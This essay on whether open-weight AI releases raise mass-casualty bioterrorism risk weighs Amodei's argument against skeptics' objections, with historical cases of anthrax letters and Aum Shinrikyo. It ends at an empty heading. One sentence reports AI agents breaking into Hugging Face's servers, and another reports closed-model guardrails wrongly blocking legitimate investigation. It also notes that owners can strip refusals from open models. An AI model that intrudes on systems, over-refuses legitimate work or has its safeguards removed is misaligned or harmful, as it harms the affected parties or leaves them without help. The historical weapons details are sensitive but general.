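# Skeptical replies to tail-risk arguments against open model release

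## The tail-risk argument and the objections to it

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the billions of numerical parameters, set during training, that determine how the model responds. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own hardware and modify it. The weights of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stay with the company, and customers use the model over the internet. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* explains that a release that is open source in the strict sense also includes the training data and code. This difference matters little for misuse, since the weights are enough to run and alter the model.

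Some people argue that developers should not publish the weights of highly capable models, because one attacker with such a model's help might kill thousands or millions of people. This is a tail-risk argument, meaning that it concerns a very unlikely outcome so harmful that it may account for most of the expected loss. Skeptics answer that people both able and willing to attempt mass murder are extremely rare, that practical obstacles stop attackers more than missing information does, that the danger existed before AI, and that such worst-case reasoning would justify banning any technology. The dispute became a political issue in July 2026, when Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, came close to the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the model's debut set off an industry campaign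 in defence of open weights while the Trump administration weighed action against open-source models.

### Why publication is irreversible

A company that runs a closed model sees incoming requests and can refuse some of them, close accounts, or add filters for every customer long after launch. The publisher of an open-weight model gives up this control. Requests no longer pass through its servers, later safeguards protect only the copies whose owners install them, and users can remove the refusals that the developer trained into the model. Taking down the original file doesn't help, because the copies remain. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on such models are "effectively meaningless" (*Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*). Khawam (2026) makes the same point about loss of control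 in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, though he thinks governments can still act at certain chokepoints.

A company that misjudges a closed model can correct the error when it notices, but an error in publishing weights lasts as long as somebody keeps a copy. Freedom from supervision also has legitimate uses. When OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, Hugging Face investigated with open-weight models because the guardrails on leading closed models had misclassified its work as an attack.

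### Amodei's statement of the argument

The fullest recent version of the argument is *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of some 20,000 words that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published on 26 January 2026. Kahn (2026) reviewed it the next day in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. Amodei argues that killing on a large scale takes both motive and ability, and that until now few people have had both. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a disciplined temperament and a promising career, so they have much to lose and little reason to want mass death. Someone who does want it is more often a disturbed loner without the patience or skill. He adds that motive and ability may even be negatively correlated.

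AI could break that correlation. Amodei worries less about a model reciting dangerous facts than about one coaching a person of average ability through a process that takes weeks or months, much as technical support helps somebody fix a computer. The loner would then have the virologist's ability as well as his own motive. Amodei suspects that there are many malicious but otherwise average people, and that if killing millions became easy, "sooner or later one of them will do it". He is adding up small chances over millions of people and several years, and says he would bet against an attack happening as soon as it becomes possible.

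The idea is older than the current models. Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13: Ord on Biorisk)*, opens his critique with a remark by the philosopher Toby Ord, who said that as biotechnology spreads, the pool of people that might include someone omnicidal grows thousands or millions of times larger. Amodei adds a mechanism by which people could join that pool without graduate training.

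Many known terrorists were fairly well educated, which looks like evidence against a negative correlation between skill and the motive to kill. Amodei replies in a footnote that this is a selection effect. If only skilled people can succeed, then the successful attackers on record will be skilled, however rare the motive is among skilled people. The reply is logically sound, but it also means that the record provides little evidence about how many unskilled people would attempt a mass killing if they could. Amodei predicts that a substantial number would, by analogy with school shootings, and his argument depends a good deal on that analogy.

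The essay concerns AI in general. Amodei applied the argument to published weights in a blog post of July 2026. He calls misuse his secondary concern, behind authoritarian governments with powerful AI, and says open weights potentially carry a higher risk than closed models because they are hard to guard or monitor and "cannot be withdrawn". He also expects biology to favour the attacker, since a capable model might help turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while vaccines and other defences take years to organise. Yet he opposes a ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wants mandatory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Anthropic sells closed models and competes with open ones, so some critics have accused it of protecting its business. He answers that bans on open-weight models would do nothing about attackers,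 who are unlikely to be legitimate American companies.

### Counting expected deaths

A simple product shows where the two sides disagree:

**Expected deaths a year = number of people who would try × chance that each succeeds × deaths per success**

For a decision about publication, the figure that matters is the marginal risk: the product with the release minus the product without it.

Amodei's point about correlation means that we can't estimate the risk from a single average chance of success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one skilled person a year would attempt a mass-casualty attack, with a 1 in 100 chance of killing 100,000 people. Expected deaths are 1,000 a year. Suppose also that 1,000 unskilled people a year would try but have no chance of success, so they add nothing to that figure. If an AI model gives each of them a 1 in 10,000 chance, they add 10,000 expected deaths a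 year, raising the total to 11,000, even though each is still a hundred times less likely to succeed than the skilled attacker. If only ten unskilled people would try, they add 100. The increase therefore depends on the number of unskilled people who would try if they had some prospect of success, which nobody has observed.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) gives a more detailed version for lone attackers who engineer viruses. The model has six parameters: how many people have a given level of training, what share of them could make a virus in a laboratory, what share would still be caught or stopped, what share would try in a given year, how often an attack would cause an epidemic, and how many people would then die. Righetti estimates these separately for biology PhDs, science graduates and everybody else, which accounts for the correlation. His 90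 per cent ranges for expected deaths span more than a factor of a hundred.

The factors also affect one another. If an attack looks easier, more people may attempt it, so a model could raise the number of attempts even if it barely improves the chance of success.

### The four objections

One objection is that capable attackers are extremely rare. American universities produce nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks remain exceedingly rare. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer, for *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, that having the skills does not necessarily mean wanting to use them. Drawing on interviews with biosecurity professionals, Olvera adds in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* that biological weapons are bad weapons because an attacker cannot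 time them, aim them or easily protect his own side. People who want to do harm still weigh drawbacks and benefits, and AI also makes bombs, chemical weapons and cyberattacks easier, so it doesn't yet give them much reason to switch to biological weapons.

Amodei calls a version of this the best objection he has met. A biological attack might infect its author, lacks the military glamour that many violent people look for, and takes months of patience. But he thinks this is "very flimsy protection", since motives change, some ideological terrorists are patient, and the motive "only has to materialize once". The blogger jefftk, in *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks*, gives another reason to distrust the past frequency of attacks. A person who believed the world would be better without humans might see no point in a small attack, and so would not appear in the statistics until an attempt to kill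 everyone became feasible. The absence of a past catastrophe is also limited evidence, because even if the yearly chance of one were 1 per cent, there would be about a two-in-three chance of going forty years without one. But none of this shows that the motive is common. The rarity of attacks among so many biology PhDs is good evidence about trained biologists but weak evidence about the untrained people Amodei has in mind, and his own evidence about those people is mostly the school-shooting analogy.

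One objection is that practical barriers matter more than information, which limits how far a model can raise an attacker's chance of success. In *Propaganda or Science*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023) proposes a "blocker principle", under which anyone who wants to restrict open models should have evidence that missing information is a significant part of what stops attackers. 1a3orn draws a comparison with the atomic bomb, where the main obstacle is obtaining refined uranium, so governments can control the uranium and leave physics textbooks alone. If other barriers make up 99.9 per cent of the difficulty, 1a3orn reasons, a language model can remove only the remaining 0.1 per cent.

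An attack succeeds only if every stage succeeds, so the chances of getting through each stage multiply. If an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of getting the knowledge right and a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through everything else, the overall chance of success is 1 in 10,000. A model that raises the 10 per cent to 50 raises the overall chance to 1 in 2,000, which is still small but five times what it was. Strong practical barriers therefore keep the total risk low, but a model can still increase that risk by a large proportion. How reassuring the low total is depends on how many people try and how many would die.

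Writers also disagree about what counts as information. Much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on this barrier and that models can put many of the elements of success into words. Olvera's article grants that AI can also help with planning and coordination. Amodei reports that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested AI help perhaps doubled or tripled a person's chance of completing a task in several relevant areas, an increase known as uplift, but his essay does not set out the data. 1a3orn had already complained in 2023 that outsiders could not examine the evidence behind Anthropic's warnings.

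**The danger existed before AI.** If an attacker could get the same help elsewhere, the expected harm is nearly the same with the release as without it, so the marginal risk is close to zero, however large the total risk. 1a3orn's "substitution principle" therefore requires evidence that models provide, or will provide, information that people cannot easily get from the internet, textbooks or videos. 1a3orn illustrates this by parodying a passage in which researchers say that language models simplify information and spare people the trouble of searching many pages. The parody replaces the models with Google search, and 1a3orn observes that few readers would conclude that Google should be outlawed.

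A 2026 version comes from the virologist Marc Eloit, whom Wain-Hobson quotes in *Anthropic Park 2*. Eloit judged that, without AI, people could still have done everything he saw in Anthropic's recent report on misuse, but he conceded that AI puts the protocols "within reach of a wider audience". That concession matters because the tail-risk argument is about the wider audience. A protocol that an expert can find and follow may be useless to a novice, and Amodei maintains that search engines never supplied all the practical know-how. So "easily" in the principle has to mean easily for a particular kind of person. Because the same help may be redundant for a virologist but new to the loner, a test of substitution has to use people like the attackers in question.

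**The same reasoning would ban any technology.** Someone making the fourth objection can accept all three factors and still dispute the conclusion drawn from their product. Because there is no limit to the deaths per success one can imagine, even a minute chance can give an alarming result. Amodei is open to this charge when he writes that some of these risks are obscure and may seem unlikely, but that the scale of the consequences makes them a first-class concern. The extreme form of this reasoning, which philosophers call fanaticism, holds that a large enough harm outweighs any sure good, however improbable the harm. A reader who favours open source commented on 1a3orn's essay that bioweapon makers also use electric lighting, computers and paper, and that nobody would ban paper because it is useful for laboratory notebooks. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, in Breakthrough Journal, accepts that people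 may use AI to do terrible damage, but calls for closer scrutiny of the assumptions and mathematics behind catastrophic claims and argues that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit.

The product also leaves out benefits. 1a3orn notes that the 2001 anthrax attacks killed five people, and argues that if open models sped up cures for several cancers, the benefit could outweigh the harm from even a hundred such attacks. Another reader replied that attacks of that size are the wrong comparison because biosecurity specialists fear deaths in the billions, and that a model good enough to help cure cancer would probably help a bioterrorist too.

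Two tests in the same discussion would exempt paper without exempting every AI model. The first is whether a technology helps weapon-making more than it helps other work, and the second is whether it helps attackers more than defenders. Amodei thinks advanced biology may fail the second test. If he is right, the tail-risk argument need not extend to every technology, though he presents this as a worry to be settled by testing. An expected loss too small to justify a ban may still justify a test before release.

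### Three claims that people confuse

"Open models are not dangerous" can mean that current models are harmless, that future models will be harmless, or that the drawbacks of restricting release outweigh the benefits. Each claim needs different evidence, and people on both sides switch between them without saying so.

A finding that current models are harmless applies only to the systems studied, and it goes out of date. In December 2024, Hooker and her co-authors concluded in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that the available studies did not show an immediate risk from the language models and biological tools of the time, and that those studies were often speculative or methodologically immature. In October 2026, the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* reported that leading developers and government AI institutes treat a major AI-enabled terror event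 as a credible concern. Their concern does not prove that the models are dangerous, but the 2024 finding cannot settle whether the models of 2026 are safe.

Few skeptics say outright that future models will be harmless. Olvera's article allows that the risk could change, for example through automated laboratories, and the reader who defended the paper thought that "AI isn't useful for making bioweapons" was "ultimately a losing argument". Even so, one side often argues about present models while the other argues about future ones. 1a3orn attacked a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI as a case for banning powerful open models. Commenters pointed to a footnote saying that the paper does not claim existing models are already too risky. One of them complained that open-source advocates keep refuting a claim about present systems that no serious person makes. Another answered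 that an author of a paper on pandemic agents had just said that the release of Llama 2, Meta's open model of 2023, had harmed everyone on Earth.

One can accept that some models are dangerous and still argue that restricting them would do more harm than good. The Cato Institute takes roughly this position, saying that the greater risk at present is what government restriction would do to innovation and liberty. Anyone defending this position has to estimate the value of open models' benefits and how much a given rule would reduce the danger, and a study of what novices can do in a laboratory provides neither estimate.

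Which claim matters most depends on the decision. A developer about to publish a model needs to know whether that model is harmless and will remain so after others modify it and connect it to new tools. A legislature writing a rule for future models has to forecast their risks and then weigh the drawbacks of the rule.

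## The 2001 anthrax letters and how rare capable attackers are

In September and October 2001, somebody mailed at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to two American senators and to news organisations in New York and Florida. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The government concluded that the sender was one of the country's leading anthrax researchers, the kind of person Amodei expects to have the ability to carry out such an attack but not the motive.

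The US Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) reports that about 10,000 people took antibiotics as a precaution, spores contaminated 35 postal facilities and mailrooms, and a sorting centre in New Jersey did not reopen until March 2005. The dead included two postal workers, a hospital employee and a 94-year-old woman who probably caught anthrax from mail that had picked up stray spores.

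### The evidence against Bruce Ivins

Investigators looked into more than 1,000 people, and for years they could not tell whether a state, a terrorist organisation or one person had sent the letters. In 2002 their interest in Steven Hatfill, a former army researcher whom they later excluded, became widely known. In 2007 genetic tests led them to a flask of spores that Bruce Ivins had created and kept at the army's infectious-disease institute in Maryland. Ivins had worked alone there late at night before each mailing, which was not his habit, and investigators ruled out everybody else with access to the flask. He died by suicide in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so no court tested the evidence. The government announced in 2010 that he had acted alone.

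The government closed the case before a committee of scientists had finished an independent review of the laboratory work, which the FBI had requested in 2008. In the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011), the committee agreed that the spores belonged to the Ames strain and had not been genetically engineered. But it found the link to Ivins's flask weaker than prosecutors had claimed. The genetic results were consistent with the flask being the source but did not rule out others, and some of the shared mutations might have arisen independently, a possibility the FBI had not explored rigorously. The committee took no view on Ivins's guilt and did not examine the ordinary police evidence, such as his emails and the origin of the envelopes. Ivins remains the most likely sender, though the case against him is circumstantial.

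The US Department of Justice and the National Research Council committee also disagreed about how much skill the attack needed. A microbiologist who could make such spores gave investigators a list of about 12 other researchers who might have the skill and equipment. The department took the list, though incomplete, as a sign of how few such people there were, while the committee found no scientific basis for estimating the skill required. If only a few dozen people could have prepared the letters, lack of ability is enough to explain why such attacks are so uncommon. But if many more people could have done it, most of them had the means for years and didn't use them, so the explanation must be mainly that few people want to carry out such attacks.

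### A limited attack by a skilled man

Whoever sent the letters was not trying to kill as many people as possible. Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, so each victim has to be exposed to the spores directly. The first letters included an instruction to take penicillin, and the later ones identified the powder as anthrax. Both messages made it more likely that people would get treatment in time.

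Prosecutors' account of the motive fits this restraint. Ivins had spent more than 20 years on anthrax vaccines, and by the summer of 2001 the army's vaccine was failing its potency tests, critics were blaming it for illness among veterans, and his managers were thinking of moving him to another disease. After the attacks, regulators sped up the vaccine's approval and his field revived. Ivins never confessed, so prosecutors inferred the motive from his emails and remarks. If they were right, he wanted to make the country afraid of anthrax and did not need to kill large numbers of people.

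Prosecutors argued that Ivins acted because he thought he was about to lose his career, which is what Amodei expects to restrain a trained scientist. Professional success is therefore a weaker safeguard than it looks. Yet even he, with expert skill, secure access and a willingness to let strangers die, stopped far short of a mass-casualty attack. The case is a counterexample to the claim that experts never attack, but it supports the narrower claim that experts who want to kill thousands are very rare. The anthrax also reached people the sender had never written to, and a contagious agent released under an equally limited plan could spread much further.

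### The record of biological attacks

Researchers have compiled several databases of chemical and biological incidents involving non-state attackers, including a catalogue by W. Seth Carus of illicit uses of biological agents since 1900. Most entries are hoaxes. Most of the real events involved industrial chemicals that the attacker obtained ready-made, and many were murders of a single person. Between 1900 and 2000, non-state attackers using chemical or biological agents killed one person in the United States, and the anthrax letters raised that total to six. These counts are uncertain because many incidents received little attention at the time and were poorly documented.

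In August 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander pointed out, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, that the median death toll in Wikipedia's list of bioterrorist incidents is zero. Eight of the list's ten entries give a death toll, and six of those are zero. The six include the attack with the most casualties, in which followers of the Rajneeshee cult put salmonella in Oregon salad bars in 1984 and made 751 people ill. The other two are the anthrax letters and an unconfirmed report that the Polish resistance killed 200 German soldiers during the Second World War. Alexander adds that the list leaves out people the police caught before they released anything. He concludes that most bioterrorists are very bad at it, and uses this to support a proposal to hold off restrictions until a first small attack.

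The median describes the typical attack well but is little help in assessing tail risk. If 99 attacks in 100 killed nobody and the other killed a million people, the median would still be zero, but the average, which determines the expected loss, would be 10,000 deaths an attack. Nothing on the list resembles that one deadly attack, but ten entries are too few to show that it could not happen. Steph Batalis told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, whereas analysts of cyberattacks can study a huge number of successes and failures. With so few cases, she said, it is hard to tell whether a lack of knowledge or something else has stopped people.

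### Thorstad's case that the risk is exaggerated

The Vanderbilt philosopher David Thorstad's series *Exaggerating the risks* criticises claims about existential risk, meaning threats that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of such a catastrophe from engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30 over the next century. Sceptics reply that past plagues, laboratory accidents and the growing number of trained biologists show that something terrible is possible, but not that its probability is anywhere near 1 in 30. Defending the figure also requires evidence that someone in that growing pool would want to kill everyone, could make a pathogen capable of it, and would defeat the public health response.

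Thorstad also thinks that alarm can be self-defeating. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) quotes him calling for "an avoidance of panic and exaggeration" and reports his view that those most concerned about existential risk should stop insisting that it is already high. If humanity faced a 20 per cent risk of extinction each century, it could expect to last only about four more centuries, so surviving the present one would gain little. If the risk were 0.1 per cent, it could expect to last about a thousand more, and surviving this one would be worth far more.

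A forecasting tournament held between June and October 2022 gives Thorstad some support. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that both groups of participants, 80 experts and 89 people with strong forecasting records, judged biological risk less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe or human extinction. But biological risk could still be substantial even if it ranks below the other two, and the tournament ended before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

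Thorstad's critique has less force against the argument over open models, which doesn't depend on a risk of human extinction. A virus that killed a million people would leave humanity's long-term prospects roughly unchanged, so someone could agree with everything he says about Ord's figure and still refuse to publish a model that made such a virus easier to produce. The value of saving those people also doesn't depend on how many centuries humanity has left. But his demand for evidence at each step applies to the smaller catastrophe too, and the evidence is weakest about the people who would attempt it.

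### Why skill and murderous intent seldom meet

Learning to work with dangerous microbes takes years inside institutions, under supervisors and among colleagues, and the people who complete this training tend to be patient and to have other plans. "Most people don't want to do terrorism," David Manheim, who runs a research organisation concerned with long-term risks, told Transformer. "They're busy." This selection is imperfect, however. Ivins had worked on anthrax for two decades, and a therapist told a court in 2008 that he had a history of homicidal threats going back to his graduate days. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated attackers than about novices. They thought that AI would help a disgruntled virologist more than it would help an untrained person, and that the main danger may therefore come from the few people who already have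 the skills.

Organised groups usually have aims that a plague would defeat. The Rajneeshees wanted to make people too sick to vote in a local election. Some American anti-tax militants acquired ricin, a plant poison, to attack revenue officials and local police, and the FBI arrested four of them after putting informants in the group. A movement that hopes to win territory, recruits or concessions has to consider what its sympathisers will tolerate and how hard governments will strike back. A contagious disease would kill its sympathisers along with everybody else, and Olvera notes that a group would struggle to hide a programme to vaccinate its members beforehand. Apocalyptic groups such as Japan's Aum Shinrikyo are the exception, since they may welcome both the deaths and the backlash.

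Most of those who remain choose simpler weapons. Pate's chronology of chemical, biological and radiological incidents in 1999 and 2000 lists the agents that people used or possessed. Of its 178 entries, 47 involve tear gas and 13 involve acid. Only 12 involve ricin or an identified microbe, and seven of those involve HIV. Pate says that most of the agents were household materials and that this may simply reflect how easy they were to get.

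Few people try to cause as many deaths as possible, even by simple methods. A reader replying to Ryan Greenblatt's *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025) recalled a contest in which the security writer Bruce Schneier collected ideas for doing great damage with few resources. The reader said that the contest produced plenty of ideas and that terrorists do not act on them. This is good evidence for the skeptics, because if many people wanted to maximise deaths and lacked only virology, more of them would already be using methods that don't need it. Greenblatt agreed that the small number of potential bioterrorists reduces the risk substantially, but he doubted that anyone could be confident that no one would make even a slightly competent attempt.

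A capable AI model affects some of these obstacles more than others. It could let people skip the years of training, and so avoid the selection that happens during them. It does much less to change what a political movement wants or how its supporters would react to a plague. Attackers might also still prefer simpler weapons, since AI helps with those too. The skeptical case therefore depends on how much of the past restraint came from the need for training and how much from people's aims, and the historical record does not separate the two.

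### What fifty years without an attack can establish

No non-state attacker has caused a pandemic in the past 50 years. Suppose that the chance of such an attack is the same every year, call it *p*, and that the years are independent. The probability of 50 years without one is then

**(1 − p)^50**

The 95 per cent upper bound on *p* is the value at which a record this quiet would occur one time in twenty. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 5.8 per cent. A common shortcut is to divide three by the number of years, and 3/50 gives 6 per cent. The record cannot exclude values below the bound, and the true figure may be far lower.

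Greenblatt estimates that publishing models able to give amateurs significant help would raise the chance of a pandemic like COVID-19 by somewhat more than 0.1 per cent a year. With a constant risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of 50 years without an attack is 95 per cent, compared with 100 per cent if there is no risk, so 50 such years hardly help to tell the two apart. Lowering the upper bound to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 years without an attack. None of this is evidence that the risk is 0.1 per cent, and anyone who proposes that figure has to support it in some other way.

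Failed attempts can be more informative. If one serious attempt in a hundred succeeded, a risk of 0.1 per cent a year would imply an attempt every ten years, or about five in half a century. Historians would probably know of some of them, so a shortage of serious attempts counts against that version of the risk. If half of all attempts succeeded, the same risk would imply only one attempt every 500 years, and the record would very likely be empty. The skeptics' evidence is therefore strong against a danger from many clumsy attempts but weak against one from very few competent attempts.

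The calculation also assumes that the yearly chance stays constant, which is the point in dispute. Capable AI models did not exist for almost all of those 50 years, so the record can supply a baseline but cannot show how much a new model would change it.

### How large the pool might become

Olvera reports two estimates of how many Americans could misuse the genome of a virus. Matt Sharkey of RAND, a research institute, estimated that 20,000 to 30,000 people in universities have the technical ability and the equipment, but he thought only about a third of them could work out the method alone. Michael Montague, a biologist, excluded people who lack long unsupervised access to a laboratory or skill in one especially difficult step, and arrived at 40 to 70. The two estimates differ by a factor of at least a hundred, and neither considers how many of these people would be willing to misuse the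 genome.

If one in a million people able to start a pandemic tried to do so each year, a rate chosen purely for illustration, the 30,000 specialists at the top of Sharkey's range would include 0.03 attackers a year, or about one every 33 years. If an AI model made 30 million people able, the same rate would produce 30 attackers a year. This calculation illustrates Ord's remark about the growing pool and shows why the rarity of attackers, which protects us today, might stop doing so.

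The step from 0.03 to 30 assumes that the newcomers are as willing as the specialists, and it does not yet account for how often they succeed. The table varies both factors, assuming that specialists succeed 1 time in 10. All the numbers are invented.

| Case | Able people | Attackers a year | Chance each succeeds | Successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists only | 30,000 | 0.03 | 1 in 10 | 0.003 |
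| Specialists ten times less willing | 30,000 | 0.003 | 1 in 10 | 0.0003 |
| Large pool with specialists' skill | 30 million | 30 | 1 in 10 | 3 |
| Large pool that usually fails | 30 million | 30 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.003 |
| Same pool, and only 1 in 100 of the willing persists | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.00003 |

If the newcomers acquire a specialist's full skill, there are three successful attacks a year. If they succeed one time in 10,000, all 30 million together add only as much risk as the original specialists, so the total doubles. A doubling may still be too much for a catastrophe of this size, but it is far smaller than a thousandfold increase.

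A link between skill and restraint can change the result in either direction. If training goes with restraint and specialists are ten times less willing than other people, the present risk is lower than it seems, and the 30 million who usually fail would add ten times the specialists' risk, which is what Amodei worries about. But the traits that make people want to kill at random may also make it hard for them to carry out a plan over many months, even with an AI model's advice. If only one willing person in a hundred would persist, the newcomers add 1 per cent to the risk from specialists in the table's first row. An AI model can supply knowledge more easily than persistence, though a model that took over more of the work would make persistence matter less.

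The assumed rate of one in a million is hard to check. If Sharkey's 30,000 people had existed for all 50 years, they would have had 1.5 million person-years in which to try to start a pandemic. None of them is known to have tried, so the same shortcut gives an upper bound of about two attackers per million people a year. The record is therefore consistent with the assumed rate, but also with a rate a hundred times lower. There is no such bound for untrained people, because they have never had the means to start a pandemic.

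### Whether publicity would create imitators

Assuming a fixed rate of willingness may be wrong for another reason. Greenblatt suggests that an early AI-assisted attack, or heavy press coverage of one, could give the idea to people who would not otherwise have had it, and that biological attacks might then spread by imitation, as mass shootings seem to have done in the United States. If willingness rose from one to ten per million, the large pool would contain 300 attackers instead of 30. The attacks would also come in clusters, so a long quiet period would be weaker evidence that the danger is low than the calculation with independent years implies. Greenblatt worries that even a public discussion like his own might make AI-enabled bioterrorism more prominent.

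The anthrax letters offer a partial test, since few crimes have received more attention. Some people did copy the method, and letters containing ricin reached American mail facilities in 2003 and 2013 but killed no one. Olvera counts the anthrax letters as the only fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s. The publicity did not produce a wave of deadly attacks, which supports the skeptics. The comparison with shootings is imperfect, however, because many Americans can buy a gun in a shop. After 2001 a would-be imitator still needed anthrax and the skill to prepare it, and most could manage only a hoax. No one knows how many of the hoaxers would have sent anthrax if they could.

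## Aum Shinrikyo and the Oslo bomber as tests of practical barriers

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and spent five years trying to kill on an enormous scale. Its failures are therefore good evidence about practical barriers, which are obstacles other than a lack of written information. People who doubt those barriers point to Anders Breivik, the Norwegian who bombed government offices in Oslo in 2011. He had no scientific training or helpers and taught himself difficult chemistry from written sources.

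Aum grew out of a yoga school that Shoko Asahara, a partly blind acupuncturist, opened in Tokyo in 1984. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* puts its membership in Japan at about 10,000 by 1995. Asahara preached that an apocalypse was coming. In 1990 the cult spent about $7 million on a parliamentary election in which he won only 1,783 votes. The defeat hardened his belief that ordinary people were not worth saving, and that spring his lieutenants began trying to make biological weapons.

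Most of the detailed evidence on Aum comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute. The study, revised in 2012 and also published in Japanese, relies on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the cult, several of them on death row. The prison limited each interview to an hour and allowed no recording. The head of the biological programme refused to take part, so the account of his work depends largely on colleagues' memories.

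### What Aum attempted and what it achieved

Seiichi Endo, the head of Aum's biological programme, had studied at a university of agriculture and veterinary medicine and begun postgraduate research on viruses before he joined Aum. In 1990 his team brewed hundreds of tonnes of liquid that they believed contained botulinum toxin, a nerve poison. They sprayed it from trucks 20 to 40 times, at targets that included the parliament, Narita airport and two American naval bases. Nobody is known to have fallen ill. One member slipped into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning.

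Endo turned to anthrax in 1992, and in 1993 the cult sprayed it from the roof of one of its buildings and then from trucks. Neighbours complained about the smell, but again nobody seems to have caught the disease. Later genetic analysis matched the bacteria to a harmless vaccine strain. Two former leaders told the interviewers that the team had known this but believed Endo could make the strain lethal. Asahara eventually suspected that American warnings about biological terrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste time.

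The chemical programme went better. Masami Tsuchiya, who had a master's degree in chemistry, read up on nerve agents in a university library in 1993 and made a small amount of sarin within about a month of setting up his equipment. His superiors then ordered 70 tonnes. The cult built a factory that the United Nations later valued at $30 million, and about 100 members worked there, but it never produced any sarin. The sarin that killed people came from laboratory batches.

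On 27 June 1994 the Aum Shinrikyo cult released sarin in Matsumoto, hoping to kill judges who were about to rule in a lawsuit involving it. The wind carried the gas into nearby homes. Eight people died and about 200 were injured, but the judges survived. On 20 March 1995 five members released sarin on Tokyo subway trains during the morning rush, killing 13 people. Official figures list more than 6,000 injured, though Danzig and colleagues think only several hundred had serious physical injuries.

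The attack killed thirteen people, far fewer than Asahara wanted. But that toll understates what the cult could do with chemicals. Two months earlier, it had destroyed a stock of purer sarin because it feared a police search. Aum would have killed more people with that stock, or with a better way of spreading the sarin it had. The practical barriers to chemical weapons limited the damage but didn't prevent an attack, while those to biological weapons seem to have stopped the cult completely.

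### Why the programmes failed

A lack of publicly available information explains little of the cult's failure. Danzig and colleagues found that it had few problems getting money, relevant literature or the supplies its leaders wanted. But it lacked reliable knowledge about its own products. Members tested the supposed botulinum toxin on 2,000 to 3,000 mice and saw no sign of poisoning, but some of the mice died anyway, which left the result uncertain. When the anthrax failed, Endo blamed the sprayers and others blamed the bacteria. The cult never settled the question, and the researchers who interviewed its leaders nearly 20 years later couldn't settle it either.

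Lack of skill was a much larger problem. Endo had trained with viruses but was trying to make weapons that depended on bacteria. When the study came out, Danzig, a former US navy secretary, said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", while a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Even Tsuchiya lacked the skills to run a factory. The factory's managers tried to scale up a laboratory process without knowing how to run an industrial project, and the cult failed to recruit an experienced Russian engineer. The homemade sprayers clogged, overheated and caught fire.

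Poor organisation made the shortage of skill worse. Aum needed secrecy, so it could not advertise for a bacteriologist and instead gave each job to whichever trusted member seemed closest to qualified. Rank also counted for more than competence. Endo's rank, which he owed largely to his religious standing and fundraising, protected his programme through repeated failures. Tsuchiya ranked low, and his superiors had him making LSD and other drugs alongside the sarin. When another member introduced a method that Tsuchiya considered worse, Tsuchiya protested and was severely reprimanded. Hideo Murai, who supervised the weapons work, ignored a warning that a truck built to release sarin would catch fire. The truck caught fire during an attack, and one of the two men aboard needed an antidote to survive.

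Haste caused the cult's other problems. Endo's team moved to mass production without confirming that it had an effective agent. Builders rushed the sarin factory, poor welding led to leaks, and the cult shut the plant in December 1994. In March 1995 the leaders learned that the police, who had missed many earlier signs, would raid the cult on 22 March. They planned the subway attack on 18 March and carried it out two days later. The sarin they made for it was about half as strong as the batch released at Matsumoto, and the attackers failed to puncture three of their 11 bags.

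Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the CNAS study, calls the biological failure "over determined". He thinks that even if the cult had obtained dangerous bacteria, it would probably have struggled to grow them, and that if it had grown them, its members would almost certainly have exposed themselves while producing and spreading them. But he also thinks bungling harmed the programme as much as the inherent difficulty of the work did, so a more careful group might do better. Danzig and colleagues stress that the cult kept returning to these weapons and learned from some of its mistakes. One of their informants believed the factory would have worked within a few years.

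Skeptics can fairly cite Aum as evidence that money, scientific education and published papers are not enough for a biological attack. The evidence that no small group could carry one out is much weaker, because it comes from a single badly run programme, and nobody can say how many of its failures a better-run group would have repeated.

### Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on tacit knowledge

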